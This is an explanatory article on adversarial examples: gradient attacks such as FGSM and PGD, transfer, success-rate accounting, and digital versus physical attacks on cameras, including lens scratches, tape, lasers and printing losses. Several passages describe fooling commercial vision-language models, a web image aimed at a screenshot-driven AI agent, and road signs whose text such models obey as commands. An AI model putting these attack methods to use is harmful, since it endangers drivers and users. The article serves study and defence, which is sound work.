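# Digital and physical adversarial attacks, synthetic patterns, and attack inputs made with generative adversarial networks

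## Adversarial noise and how it is computed

An adversarial attack gives a machine-learning model an input computed to make the model err. In the classic case, the attacker takes a photograph that an image classifier labels correctly and changes its pixel values by small amounts. The classifier returns a wrong label, often with high confidence, while a person notices no change. The set of changes is called an *adversarial perturbation*, or adversarial noise. The altered photograph is an *adversarial example*, an input crafted so that a model gets it wrong although a human would not.

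Research on adversarial attacks began before the present generation of neural networks, and *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field, dates the first work to 2004. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, used gradients to get malicious PDF files past malware detectors. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that changes too small to see could change the output of deep image networks, and coined the term "adversarial examples". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search of the earlier work with a one-line formula.

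### The classifier, its loss and its gradient

A classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written as θ in the formulas below. Its input x is a list of numbers. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, the list has 150,528 entries, one for each pixel in each of three colour channels. The classifier outputs a probability for every class, and the class with the highest probability is the predicted label.

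The loss, J(θ, x, y), measures how wrong the output is for an input x whose correct class is y. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class, so it is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

Training lowers the loss by changing the parameters. An algorithm called backpropagation computes how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. These rates form the gradient, and training moves the parameters a small step against it. An attacker can instead keep the parameters fixed and use backpropagation to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ, which has one entry for each pixel value. The attacker then moves the pixel values along this gradient to raise the loss.

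### What adversarial noise is not

Classifiers tolerate far more random noise than adversarial noise, which is computed to cause errors. Szegedy and colleagues tested both on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. Perturbations computed for specific networks, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced accuracy to 0%.

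Adversarial noise also differs from a corrupted sensor reading. Dirt on a lens or heavy file compression can cause errors without any attacker. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large vision models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of ordinary image change, such as JPEG compression and brightness adjustment, and found that the models were generally not robust to them. A wrong label on a degraded picture is therefore poor evidence of an attack. In a borderline case, an attacker may try many compression settings and keep the one that fools the model. That change is adversarial because the attacker selected it for its effect on the model.

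Data poisoning changes the model by tampering with its training data, whereas an adversarial perturbation changes only the model's input. *When Not to Classify* (2017) lists data poisoning and test-time evasion as separate attack types, and Biggio and colleagues define the attacker as unable to change the training data.

### The fast gradient sign method

The formula of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), is

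x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 if raising that pixel value raises the loss, or −1 if lowering it does. The attack then adds the same small amount ε to each pixel value marked +1 and subtracts it from each one marked −1. The computation takes about one forward and one backward pass through the network, which *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) cites to explain why evaluators still use the method.

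The number ε is the most that any pixel value may change from its original. Mathematicians write this limit as ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε and call it a max-norm (or ℓ∞) bound. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so ε = 4/255 lets each value change by at most four levels. Some papers give ε in levels and others scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so a reader who confuses the two conventions will be wrong by a factor of 255.

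An attack result means very little without its ε, because ε limits how visible the change to the image can be. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, kept to 16 levels or fewer in most of their experiments because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image network, gave a photograph by altering pixels by a single level, the smallest step an 8-bit file can record. On MNIST they allowed 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, about 64 levels, and FGSM drove the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9%. A change of that size is plainly visible, but they argue that people can still read the digits easily because an MNIST pixel means "ink" or "no ink". Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker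 who can change pixels by more than half their range can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, which people couldn't classify either.

The max norm is one of several ways to measure the size of a perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues minimised its Euclidean length (the ℓ2 norm), and other attacks limit how many pixels may change (ℓ0). These norms are only proxies for whether a person would notice the change. Adversarial patches are not designed to go unnoticed and use conspicuous patterns instead.

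### Why tiny changes add up

The effect is easy to calculate for a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, each weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and ε = 0.01.

To raise the score, the attacker increases each input with a positive weight by 0.01 and decreases each input with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the score, so 10,000 changes add 10.

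If the sign of each change is instead chosen at random, the changes are as large as before, but each contributes +0.001 or −0.001 to the score with equal chance, and most of the total cancels. The variances of independent contributions add up to 10,000 × 0.001² = 0.01, so the score typically moves by the square root of that, 0.1. Crafted noise of the same size moves it by 10, a hundred times as far. If the model classifies a picture as "cat" when the score is below zero and this picture scores −3, the crafted noise raises the score to +7, while random noise leaves it between −3.2 and −2.8 about 95% of the time.

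The factor of a hundred is the square root of 10,000. In general, with n inputs and weights of size m, aligned contributions sum to εmn and random ones to about εm√n. The attacker's advantage over random noise is therefore about √n, which grows with the number of inputs. It is 10 for 100 inputs and about 388 for the 150,528 numbers of the colour image above.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that, for linear classifiers with d inputs, noise in a random direction must be on the order of √d times larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the label. They extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary, the surface in input space where the label changes, curves only gently. They also considered an attacker who can choose the worst perturbation only within a random subspace with 1% of the input's dimensions.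 That perturbation needs to be only about ten times the minimum size, which may still be too small to see, so an attacker does not need full control of the input.

It is less certain that the same arithmetic explains the failures of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it does, since designers build these networks from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this. Networks of this kind divide the space of inputs into many regions and are linear within each one, so the linear explanation holds only if the original image and its adversarial version lie in roughly the same region. The paper found that the path between them crossed many regions, and that FGSM directions tended to cross more than random directions. FGSM still works on deep networks, and *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical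 Security Auditors* (2026) still describes the theory as incomplete. The linear example is exact for linear models and is best treated as a guide to the scale of the effect in other models.

### Many small steps instead of one

FGSM measures the gradient once, at the original image, and then takes a single long step, although in a deep network the gradient changes along the way. Kurakin and colleagues observed the consequence when they attacked Inception v3, an image classifier, using 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes. FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy at the smallest bound they tried, 2 levels, but larger bounds brought almost no further gain until 32 levels. Accuracy approached zero at 128 levels, where people could not recognise the images either.

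Their remedy, the basic iterative method, takes many small steps and computes the gradient afresh before each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, which Kurakin and colleagues set to one intensity level in their experiments. Clipping keeps each pixel value within ε of its original and between 0 and 255. If a pixel starts at 120, with ε = 4 and α = 2, two upward steps bring it to 124. A third would bring it to 126, so clipping returns it to 124. A pixel that starts at 253 can rise only to 255. At ε = 16, Kurakin and colleagues take 20 steps, enough for every pixel value to reach its limit.

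Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, is nearly the same procedure. "Projection" means returning to the permitted region, which under a max-norm bound amounts to clipping. PGD differs in that it starts from a random point within the bound, and the attacker can run it again from other points and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone would do much better, though they conceded that isolated stronger perturbations might exist.

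Taking several steps can make an attack much stronger than taking one. In *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), an undefended ResNet-50 classifier had an accuracy of 81.48% on clean images, 17.09% under FGSM and 2.00% under ten steps of PGD. The paper calls these changes to the images minimal, but the bound of 0.1, about 25 levels, is large by the standard of Kurakin and colleagues. Evaluators now often use AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), it is the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark in this area.

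### What the attacker wants and what he knows

All the formulas so far describe *untargeted* attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong label. On ImageNet such an attack may achieve little, because the classes include several breeds of sled dog and the model may merely confuse one with another. A *targeted* attack aims for a particular wrong label. The attacker replaces the correct class y in the formula with the target class and reverses the sign, so that each step lowers the loss for that class. Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class that the model rated least likely for the image, so a dog might be labelled as an aeroplane.

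Backpropagation requires the model's parameters. An attack is *white-box* if the attacker has access to them and *black-box* otherwise. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) divides black-box attacks by what the attacker can obtain. The attacker may be able to query the model and read its scores, see only its final decisions, or work on a substitute model.

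The substitute, called a surrogate, is a model the attacker controls. He computes the perturbation on the surrogate with white-box methods and then tries it on the target. *Transfer* is the success of an attack on a model other than the one it was computed on. Biggio and colleagues described the procedure for an attacker who collects data similar to the target's training set, queries the target for labels where possible and trains a surrogate on them. Because the surrogate's score predicts the target's poorly far from any training data, they added a term to the attack that pulls the malicious sample towards typical legitimate ones.

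Adversarial noise made for one network can also fool another, but it is often much less effective. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial digits for two small networks of different sizes and tested each set on the other network. The error rates were 6.6% and 20.3%, compared with 100% on the network each set was made for. Larger random noise caused no errors in either network. The figures below come from Mądry and colleagues, who attacked one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with ε set to 8 levels. The network had already undergone adversarial training, a defence that includes such attacks in the training data.

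| Attack | Model used to compute the perturbation | Accuracy of the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The target itself (white-box) | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The target itself (white-box) | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The target itself (white-box) | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy without adversarial training | 86.0% |

With a poorly matched surrogate, the attack accomplished next to nothing.

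### Counting successes

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the model makes the error the attacker wants. The rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list a ResNet-101 classifier with 71.0% accuracy on 1,000 clean ImageNet photographs and 42.2% under AutoAttack. If every image counts as an attempt, the success rate is 57.8%, but that includes the 29.0% of images the model got wrong without an attack. If only the images it first labelled correctly count, the rate is (71.0 − 42.2) / 71.0, or about 41%.

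The problem grows with object detectors, which find objects in an image and label each with a box and a class. An attacker may want to remove a box, create one where there is no object, or change a class. An attempt may mean one object, one image or one frame of video. A pattern that hides a stop sign in nine frames out of ten has a per-frame success rate of 90%, but it may still fail against a car that needs to detect the sign only once.

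### Current models

Models of 2025 and 2026 remain vulnerable, though not equally. Reznik and colleagues selected four classifiers for their robustness, including the ResNet-101 above. All four had adversarial training, but changes of at most four levels still reduced their accuracy from 71.0–79.7% to 42.2–62.3%. Undefended models do far worse. *AGC* (2026) reports that PGD reduced the average accuracy of a version of CLIP, a widely used model that links images with text, from 53.2% to 0.4% over eight datasets.

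Commercial chat models that accept images are black boxes, so attackers depend on transfer. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, computed perturbations on open models and sent the altered pictures to GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An attempt succeeded if the model described the content the attacker had chosen rather than what the picture showed. The highest self-reported success rates were 93% with no prior queries to the target model and 97% with a limited number. Results in other papers vary more. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), an existing attack that alters both a picture and its caption succeeded in about 69% of cases against two small GPT-4.1 models, but in 33% and 47% against two small GPT-5 models. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) tested targeted attacks on small open models. Success exceeded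 45% against Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at the larger perturbation bounds, but stayed at around 2% against Phi-3.5-Vision at every bound.

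## What makes an attack digital or physical

The formulas for adversarial noise are written for an attacker who can set any pixel to any value. Someone trying to fool a passing car's camera cannot set the pixels directly, but can put a sticker on a road sign, shine a light at the sign or tamper with the lens. The camera then converts the result into pixel values.

In a *digital attack*, the attacker sets the values the model receives, after any sensor has recorded its data. In a *physical attack*, the attacker changes the scene, the signal or the sensor's optics before the sensor records the data. The distinction depends only on whether the attacker acts before or after recording. Most physical attacks also begin as a computation on a file, and either kind may be visible or invisible to people.

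The distinction is also independent of what the attacker knows about the model. A doctored file sent to a service whose parameters the attacker has never seen is a digital, black-box attack, and a printed sticker computed from the exact parameters of a camera's software is a physical, white-box attack. The survey *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2025) lists both white-box and black-box physical attacks against face recognition, traffic-sign recognition and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses.

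### From the road to the prediction

When a car with a camera approaches a stop sign, the sign reflects sunlight or light from headlights towards the car. Some of this light passes through a protective cover and a lens, which focuses it on the image sensor. Each cell of the sensor gathers light for a fraction of a second, and the electronics turn the result into a number, so every later processing step works only on data. A processor in the camera makes a colour picture from the raw readings, software resizes it, an object detector draws a box around the sign, and a classifier decides which sign it is. The car then brakes or drives on.

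An attacker can interfere at every stage:

| Stage | What the attacker can do there | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| The sign | Attach a patch or sticker | Physical |
| The light | Project a pattern onto the sign, or aim a laser at the camera | Physical |
| The cover and lens | Attach a film, or scratch the surface | Physical |
| The exposure | Time pulses of light to spoil the way the camera builds a frame | Physical |
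| The camera's processor | Change its software so that it edits each picture | Digital |
| The stored or transmitted frame | Edit or replace it | Digital |
| The model's input | Add noise to the final numbers | Digital |

An intruder who has reached the car's computer can often do more harm than adding noise would. If he can rewrite the computer's memory, he may be able to replace the label "stop" directly, which is ordinary hacking and needs no adversarial example. This is probably one reason so much research on cars concerns the physical stages.

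### Light, lenses and tape

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) sorts physical attacks on cameras by where the perturbation sits: in the scene, such as a patch on a sign; in light that the attacker sends into the camera's view as it records; or on the camera itself.

Projecting light onto a sign doesn't alter the sign itself. In *Fooling and blinding self-driving cars in different ways*, a notice of a survey of vehicle vision systems, Laskov (2026) mentions a flashlight that turns a 30 km/h sign into an 80 km/h sign. The attacker must be present with the equipment, but can switch the light off or change the pattern. Against a moving car, the attacker may have to keep adjusting the light. Solanki, Amiri and colleagues (2026) note in *Blinded by the Beam* that earlier laser attacks on cameras needed constant adjustment, which made them hard to use in real time.

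An attacker can also use light to exploit the way a camera builds its picture. High-dynamic-range (HDR) cameras combine several images taken at different brightness levels. Laskov (2026) reports in *Hacking traffic cams, DVRs, and autonomous cars with a flashlight* that researchers used rapid pulses from a strong commercial flashlight to make such cameras produce dark, overexposed or distorted pictures. Attacks of this kind are always physical, but they count as jamming if the pulses merely blind the camera. The pulses are an adversarial perturbation if the attacker searches for the sequence that makes a detector miss a car that a person could still see in the picture.

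He and colleagues studied a less obvious change, a small scratch on the lens or its cover. The scratch has almost no effect in diffuse light, but when a compact bright source such as a headlight shines through it, it scatters the light into a streak across the picture. A model that estimates distance from a single image relies on outlines, shading and the place where an object meets the road, and a streak over those cues shifts its estimate. The attacker uses approximate camera specifications and a surrogate model to test candidate scratches in simulation, looking for one that works over a whole series of frames. The attacker then makes the scratch while the car is unattended and cannot adjust the attack afterward.

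When a computer added the streaks to recorded driving scenes from nuScenes, vehicles appeared up to 32% closer or 36% farther away. At those extremes, a car 50 metres ahead would seem to be at 34 or 68 metres. With a real camera, He and colleagues also tested scratched acrylic and glass covers, and the depth errors clearly exceeded the normal fluctuation.

Placing tape over a sensor is also a physical attack. In August 2026, a group from Munich presented the Perspective-Shift attack at VehicleSec, a conference on vehicle security. The attacker places a specific tape over a car's lidar or camera, both of which he can reach from outside (Laskov, 2026, *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*). Elektronikpraxis' *Autonome Fahrzeuge gegen Cyberangriffe schützen* (2026), an article on research at the Technical University of Munich, warns that even an inconspicuous film on the sensors can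 cause serious accidents. This warning gives no measure of how often the tape works.

### Where attackers have digital access

The easiest way for an attacker to gain digital access is to upload a file. Any service that accepts pictures from the public allows this, including social networks with automatic moderation, insurers that assess photographs of damage, and chatbots that accept images. In 2026, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy fooled GPT-5 and other commercial models by uploading altered pictures. They had full control of the file but no access to the models' parameters. The operator may still resize or compress an upload, so an attacker who controls the file doesn't fully control the model's input.

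A bank that opens accounts online may ask customers to film their faces with a phone or laptop. An impostor can attack this check digitally with a *virtual camera*, a program that the computer treats as a camera but that supplies whatever frames its user chooses. Specialists in biometrics call this an injection attack. If the impostor instead holds a mask, a print or a screen in front of a real camera, the attack is physical, and they call it a presentation attack.

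Injection describes only how an input reaches the model. The input may be a replayed video, a deepfake or a face with adversarial noise. In the strict sense, an adversarial example here is a picture that the model matches to the victim's face, although a bank clerk would see the impostor's own. This excludes a deepfake good enough to fool the clerk too.

Attackers can also access data inside an institution. PCtipp's *Computer-Vision-Systeme sind manipulierbar* describes RisingAttacK, a method that ranks an image's features by their importance for the attacker's aim and then makes very small changes to the most important ones. In the article's example, a hacker installs code on an X-ray machine so that the system reading its images makes wrong diagnoses. The hacker may well have installed the code in person, but the attack is still digital because the code changes the image after the detector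 has recorded it.

### Access and control compared

A digital attacker needs access to the input data, which anyone has on a public website but almost no one has in a car. A physical attacker needs to get close. For the lens scratch, He and colleagues assume unattended access for about as long as routine parking, servicing or inspection. An attacker using a projector needs a line of sight at the moment of the attack. A patch on a road sign takes one visit beforehand and then affects every car that passes, whereas a scratch or a film affects one vehicle wherever it goes.

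Control over the input differs even more. Wang, Liu and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World: A Survey*, express the difference in two formulas. A digital adversarial example is

x + δ

where x is the original input and δ the perturbation. A physical one is

x + R(M(δ), c)

Here M is manufacture, such as printing the pattern. R is re-sampling, in which a camera or another sensor records the finished object. c is the conditions at that moment, including illumination, weather, distance and viewing angle. A digital attacker sets every entry of δ to an exact intensity level. A physical attacker also chooses δ and can buy a better printer, but he doesn't choose the victim's camera or most of c, and both manufacture and re-sampling can weaken the attack. He has even less control with a scratched lens, because he sets the shape of the scratch but a stranger's headlights determine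 when and where the streak appears.

An attacker who sends the same file twice to an unchanged model gives it the same numbers both times, though a chat model may still answer differently because such models usually generate words partly at random. A roadside attacker never gets the same recording twice, and the survey *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that attacks on cameras depend on the scenario and the lighting. But physical changes have the advantage of staying in place, so one scratch can act whenever the right light and viewing angle recur during the camera's service life.

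A digital attacker can easily test many variants of an input until the operator limits his queries or becomes suspicious. An attacker who must appear before a camera with a sticker on his face can make far fewer attempts. Wei and colleagues describe a method that chose the sticker's position and pattern together, which reduced the queries from thousands to dozens. They also observe that projected light is easier to adapt than a printed pattern, which is hard to update.

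Many physical attackers test their designs on a model they run themselves. Upworthy's *Berlin is putting AI cameras on its streets* describes how the artist Simon Weckert designed a shirt to hide its wearer from YOLO, a freely available object detector. Weckert tested each software-generated pattern on YOLO and kept adjusting until the detector's confidence score for a person dropped. He had the police cameras at Kottbusser Tor in Berlin in mind, but they run different software. netzpolitik.org's *Künstler verwirrt KI-Überwachung mit Hypnose-Shirt* reports that it is unknown whether the shirt works there.

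Attacks also differ in the evidence they leave. An uploaded file may stay on the operator's server with an account name and a time attached. An edit inside a car's memory may disappear when the power goes off, and an investigator who visits the road will find an ordinary sign. If the attacker put a patch on the sign, the investigator can still find it. Projected light leaves nothing on the sign, although any recording the car keeps will contain the pattern. An unfamiliar sticker on the camera reveals the attack at the next inspection, but He and colleagues point out that a scratch looks like ordinary wear.

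### Visible and invisible changes

Physical perturbations are usually easier to see than digital ones. Wei and colleagues explain that digital perturbations are often faint and spread over the whole image, so a camera would not capture them clearly. Physical attackers generally make their patterns strong enough for a camera to register, which also makes them visible to people. Wang and colleagues describe this looser standard of concealment as "perceptible but not conspicuous". The saturated blobs of colour on Weckert's shirt are easy to see, but a passer-by is more likely to take them for fashion than for an attack.

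Some physical attacks are invisible because they use infrared light, which many camera sensors respond to but people cannot see. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes infrared laser projections that make a car's camera system detect objects that do not exist. The lens scratch is an intermediate case. A person can find it by inspecting the lens closely in good light. The streak it leaves in the recorded picture is visible but looks like flare from a dirty lens.

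Digital attacks can also be conspicuous. An attacker can paste a garish patch into a file before uploading it. He has reason to hide the change only if a person will look at the image, and many automatic systems process images that no one looks at. Researchers impose the bound ε so that they can compare results, but a real attacker can ignore it.

### Hard cases

Most doubtful cases can be settled by asking who makes the last recording before the model. The attack is physical if the victim's sensor makes it, and digital if the attacker makes it and hands over the file, since the attacker can still edit the data.

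An attacker who shows a shop's camera an adversarial image on a phone screen carries out a physical attack, because the screen is part of the scene, even though the image came from a file. If he instead photographs the screen himself and uploads the photograph, the attack is digital, and he controls the input less precisely than if he had uploaded the original file. When researchers photograph their own screens and prints, their camera stands in for the victim's, so their results bear on physical attacks.

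A printed attack, such as a form posted to an insurer, is physical if the victim scans it. The scanner holds the sheet flat at a fixed distance under its own lamp, so conditions are far steadier than for a roadside sign. If the attacker scans the form and e-mails the file, the attack is digital.

Aiming a projector or laser at a sign is a physical attack because the attacker alters the light before the camera's sensor records it. The attack is still physical if he controls the beam from a laptop and changes it many times a second, or if he aims it at the camera instead of the sign.

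A film on the lens and the Perspective-Shift tape are both physical attacks, although the scene in front of the car has not changed and the electronics work as designed. It is less clear whether every such attack produces an adversarial example. If a tape displaced the whole view, a person looking only at the recorded picture would misjudge positions too, and the fault would lie more in the measurement than in the model.

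Opening a camera's housing to install altered software takes as much physical contact as sticking a film on the camera, but the attack is digital because the software edits readings that the sensor has already taken.

An attack through a web image is digital when the target is an AI agent that operates a computer from screenshots, because no sensor takes part. The attacker places the image on a web page, the browser scales it to fit, and the agent's software captures the window and may shrink the capture before the model receives it. The attacker does not set the final pixel values directly, and he cannot be sure of the window size, the zoom, or what will appear next to his image. He can still simulate the whole process on his own computer because every step is a calculation, which he could not do for physical conditions such as the weather on a road. The attack would be physical if a robot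 viewed the same page on a monitor through its own camera.

The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports on attacks against vision-language models, which process images and text together. In these attacks, the model follows the text on a road sign as a command. The attacks are physical because the words reach the model through a camera.

Some physical attacks are tested only in software, so the evidence for them is digital. The nuScenes figures from He and colleagues come from such a test, and *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026) combined infrared light with false lidar signals in a simulation. A success rate from this kind of test applies to the road only to the extent that the simulation reproduces what the sensor would have recorded.

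### How the surveys draw the line

Wei and colleagues classify attacks by stage, with digital attacks changing pixels after camera imaging and physical attacks coming before it. They first describe physical attacks as aimed at objects, but they also count transparent films and optical elements in front of the lens as physical. Wang and colleagues classify by process and call an attack physical if the attacker's pattern is manufactured and re-sampled. Their scheme covers sound as well as images, with loudspeakers as a means of manufacture and recorders as samplers.

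The two approaches agree on stickers and prints, but classification by stage handles a scratched lens better. Wang and colleagues' formula adds a recorded perturbation to an otherwise unchanged input. This describes a patch on a sign, but the streak from a scratch depends on the lamps and reflections in the scene, so there is no fixed pattern to add. Classification by stage still works because the scratch affects the light before it reaches the sensor.

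The surveys differ most over light. Wei and colleagues treat adversarial light as a separate form, but they list an attack made with a shadow among the patches. The survey by He and colleagues groups engineered shadows and reflections with changes to the scene and puts lasers and projectors in a separate group, although its abstract mentions projections as a kind of scene manipulation. These choices don't turn a physical attack into a digital one, but they do affect counts of "patch attacks" or "light attacks". Readers can compare such counts from two surveys only after checking where each survey put the shadows and projectors.

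## What printing, cameras and distance do to a perturbation

A perturbation computed on a file usually loses some of its effect when the attacker prints it and the victim's camera records the print. This loss is the *digital-to-physical gap*. Manufacture and re-sampling, the two operations in Wang and colleagues' formula, each cover several steps, most of which remove fine detail. FGSM and PGD set the direction of change for each pixel separately, so neighbouring pixels often change in opposite directions and much of the noise is fine detail.

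### From the printer to the model's input

A colour file can specify about 16.8 million colours, but a printer can reproduce only its gamut, the range of colours its inks can form on a particular paper. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed a chart of 216 colours and scanned it. The median difference between the specified and reproduced colours was 14.4 on a standard scale where people can just notice a difference of about 1. Average colourfulness fell by 46%. A printer driver replaces colours outside the gamut with colours at its edge, so two shades that differ only by the perturbation may print the same.

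A black-and-white laser printer has no grey toner, so it imitates grey with patterns of black dots, a technique called dithering or halftoning. For *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), Mahmood, Verma and colleagues printed images of ballot bubbles at 200 pixels per inch on a printer with 1,200 dots per inch. Each pixel had room for 6 × 6 = 36 dots, enough for 37 shades of grey instead of the 256 in the file. One dot corresponds to about seven levels in the file, so a change of four levels may not add a dot. The scanned bubbles came out darker and noisier than the originals, and even without an attack, the accuracy of classifiers trained on files fell from over 99% to under 90%. *Printed and Scanned* (2026) notes that paper also scatters light, which blurs the dots further.

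Lighting does less damage to fine detail. If the light on a print falls by half, every point reflects half as much, so the perturbation weakens but keeps its shape, and the camera may compensate with a longer exposure. Glare is worse than dim light because a reflection bright enough to push pixels to their maximum value of 255 wipes out the pattern beneath it.

The lens then spreads each point of the scene over a small spot, which mixes each pixel with its neighbours. If a perturbation raises one pixel by 4 levels and lowers the next by 4, averaging the two cancels both changes. If it raises a whole block of 10 by 10 pixels by 4, the blur changes only the edges of the block.

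Most colour sensors measure only one colour at each cell. A mosaic of filters covers the cells, with two green, one red and one blue in every group of four, and software estimates the other two colour values at each cell from neighbouring cells. If an attacker raises the red value of one pixel and lowers its green value, no single cell can record both changes.

The camera's processor also reduces noise by smoothing out small deviations between neighbouring pixels, and it cannot distinguish adversarial noise from sensor noise. Processors differ between cameras, and *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) exploited slight differences in optics and processing to attack individual camera types. It also noted that earlier physical attacks were designed on the assumption that the camera would preserve their patterns.

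JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually more heavily for the fine ones. If the rounding step for a fine pattern is 40, a perturbation that gives this pattern a strength of 12 is rounded to 0 and disappears. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that compression often reversed small FGSM perturbations but failed against larger ones. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) attacked programs that detect AI-generated pictures. Light JPEG compression helped these detectors only slightly, and they still misclassified most of the attacked pictures.

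Finally, software crops the picture to the part that matters and resizes it to the model's input size. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels again. Even without shrinking, a crop that is off by half a pixel can turn a fine checkerboard of +4 and −4 into zeros, because each new pixel averages raised and lowered ones equally.

### Size, distance and angle

The number of pixels that an object covers in a picture is

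L_px = f · L / d

where L is the object's width, d its distance and f the focal length in pixels, which is the lens's focal length divided by the width of one sensor pixel. The simulated drone camera of Shrestha and colleagues has a focal length of 3.43 mm and pixels 4.82 thousandths of a millimetre wide, so f is about 711.

In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a printed pattern 30 cm wide appears 1,000 × 0.3 / 10 = 30 pixels wide at 10 m, so each pixel covers 1 cm of the print. Stripes narrower than 1 cm merge into their average colour. At 30 m the pattern is 10 pixels wide, and the limit rises to 3 cm.

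Suppose the attacker computed the pattern at 300 by 300 pixels, each 1 mm wide in print, and raised or lowered every value by 16 levels. At 10 m, one camera pixel averages 100 of these changes. If their signs are independent, they mostly cancel, typically leaving 1.6 levels. At 30 m, one camera pixel averages 900 changes and about half a level remains, less than an 8-bit file can record. Real perturbations are not entirely independent from pixel to pixel, and any part of them coarser than 3 cm remains at both distances.

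Viewing the pattern at an angle narrows it in one direction by the cosine of that angle, measured from straight on. At 60° and 10 m, the 30 cm pattern is still 30 pixels high but only 15 wide, so the camera loses detail finer than 2 cm across the width. At 70° the cosine is 0.34, so at 30 m the pattern is little more than 3 pixels wide. Movement also removes detail. A camera that shifts sideways by 5 cm during the exposure blurs a pattern 10 m away by 5 pixels.

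### The first systematic test

Until 2016, researchers did not know whether small perturbations that fool neural networks would still work through a camera. Kurakin and colleagues tested this on Inception v3 with FGSM, the basic iterative method and the iterative attack that targets the least likely class. They did not adapt the perturbations to printing or photography.

"Adversarial examples in the physical world" tested clean and adversarial versions of each image, printed side by side, several pairs to a sheet, on a Ricoh office printer at 600 dots per inch. The sheets were photographed by hand with a Nexus 5x phone. Software used QR codes in the corners to straighten each photograph and cut out the images at their original size. Photographs were discarded if the software could not read a corner code, which typically removed 3% to 6% of the images. Each combination of attack and ε was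 tested on 102 randomly chosen images.

To measure the loss, they defined the *destruction rate*. This is the share of successful attacks that stop working after the attacked image is transformed, for example by being printed and photographed. An attack is successful if the model labels the clean image correctly and the attacked one wrongly. Suppose the model labels 80 of 100 clean images correctly, and a digital attack makes it mislabel 50 of those 80. If it labels 20 of those 50 correctly after they are printed and photographed, the destruction rate is 20/50, or 40%.

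The table gives the share of images labelled correctly, followed by the destruction rate.

| Attack | ε (levels) | Attacked files | Photos of attacked prints | Photos of clean prints | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| FGSM | 8 | 30.4% | 49.0% | 70.6% | 33.3% |
| FGSM | 4 | 33.3% | 52.9% | 72.5% | 46.7% |
| FGSM | 2 | 35.3% | 54.5% | 65.7% | 61.1% |
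| Basic iterative | 16 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Basic iterative | 8 | 26.5% | 51.0% | 72.5% | 52.1% |
| Basic iterative | 4 | 12.7% | 48.0% | 63.7% | 52.4% |
| Basic iterative | 2 | 28.4% | 62.6% | 70.7% | 71.7% |
| Least likely class | 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| Least likely class | 8 | 0.0% | 69.6% | 76.5% | 86.3% |
| Least likely class | 4 | 9.8% | 75.8% | 76.8% | 90.3% |
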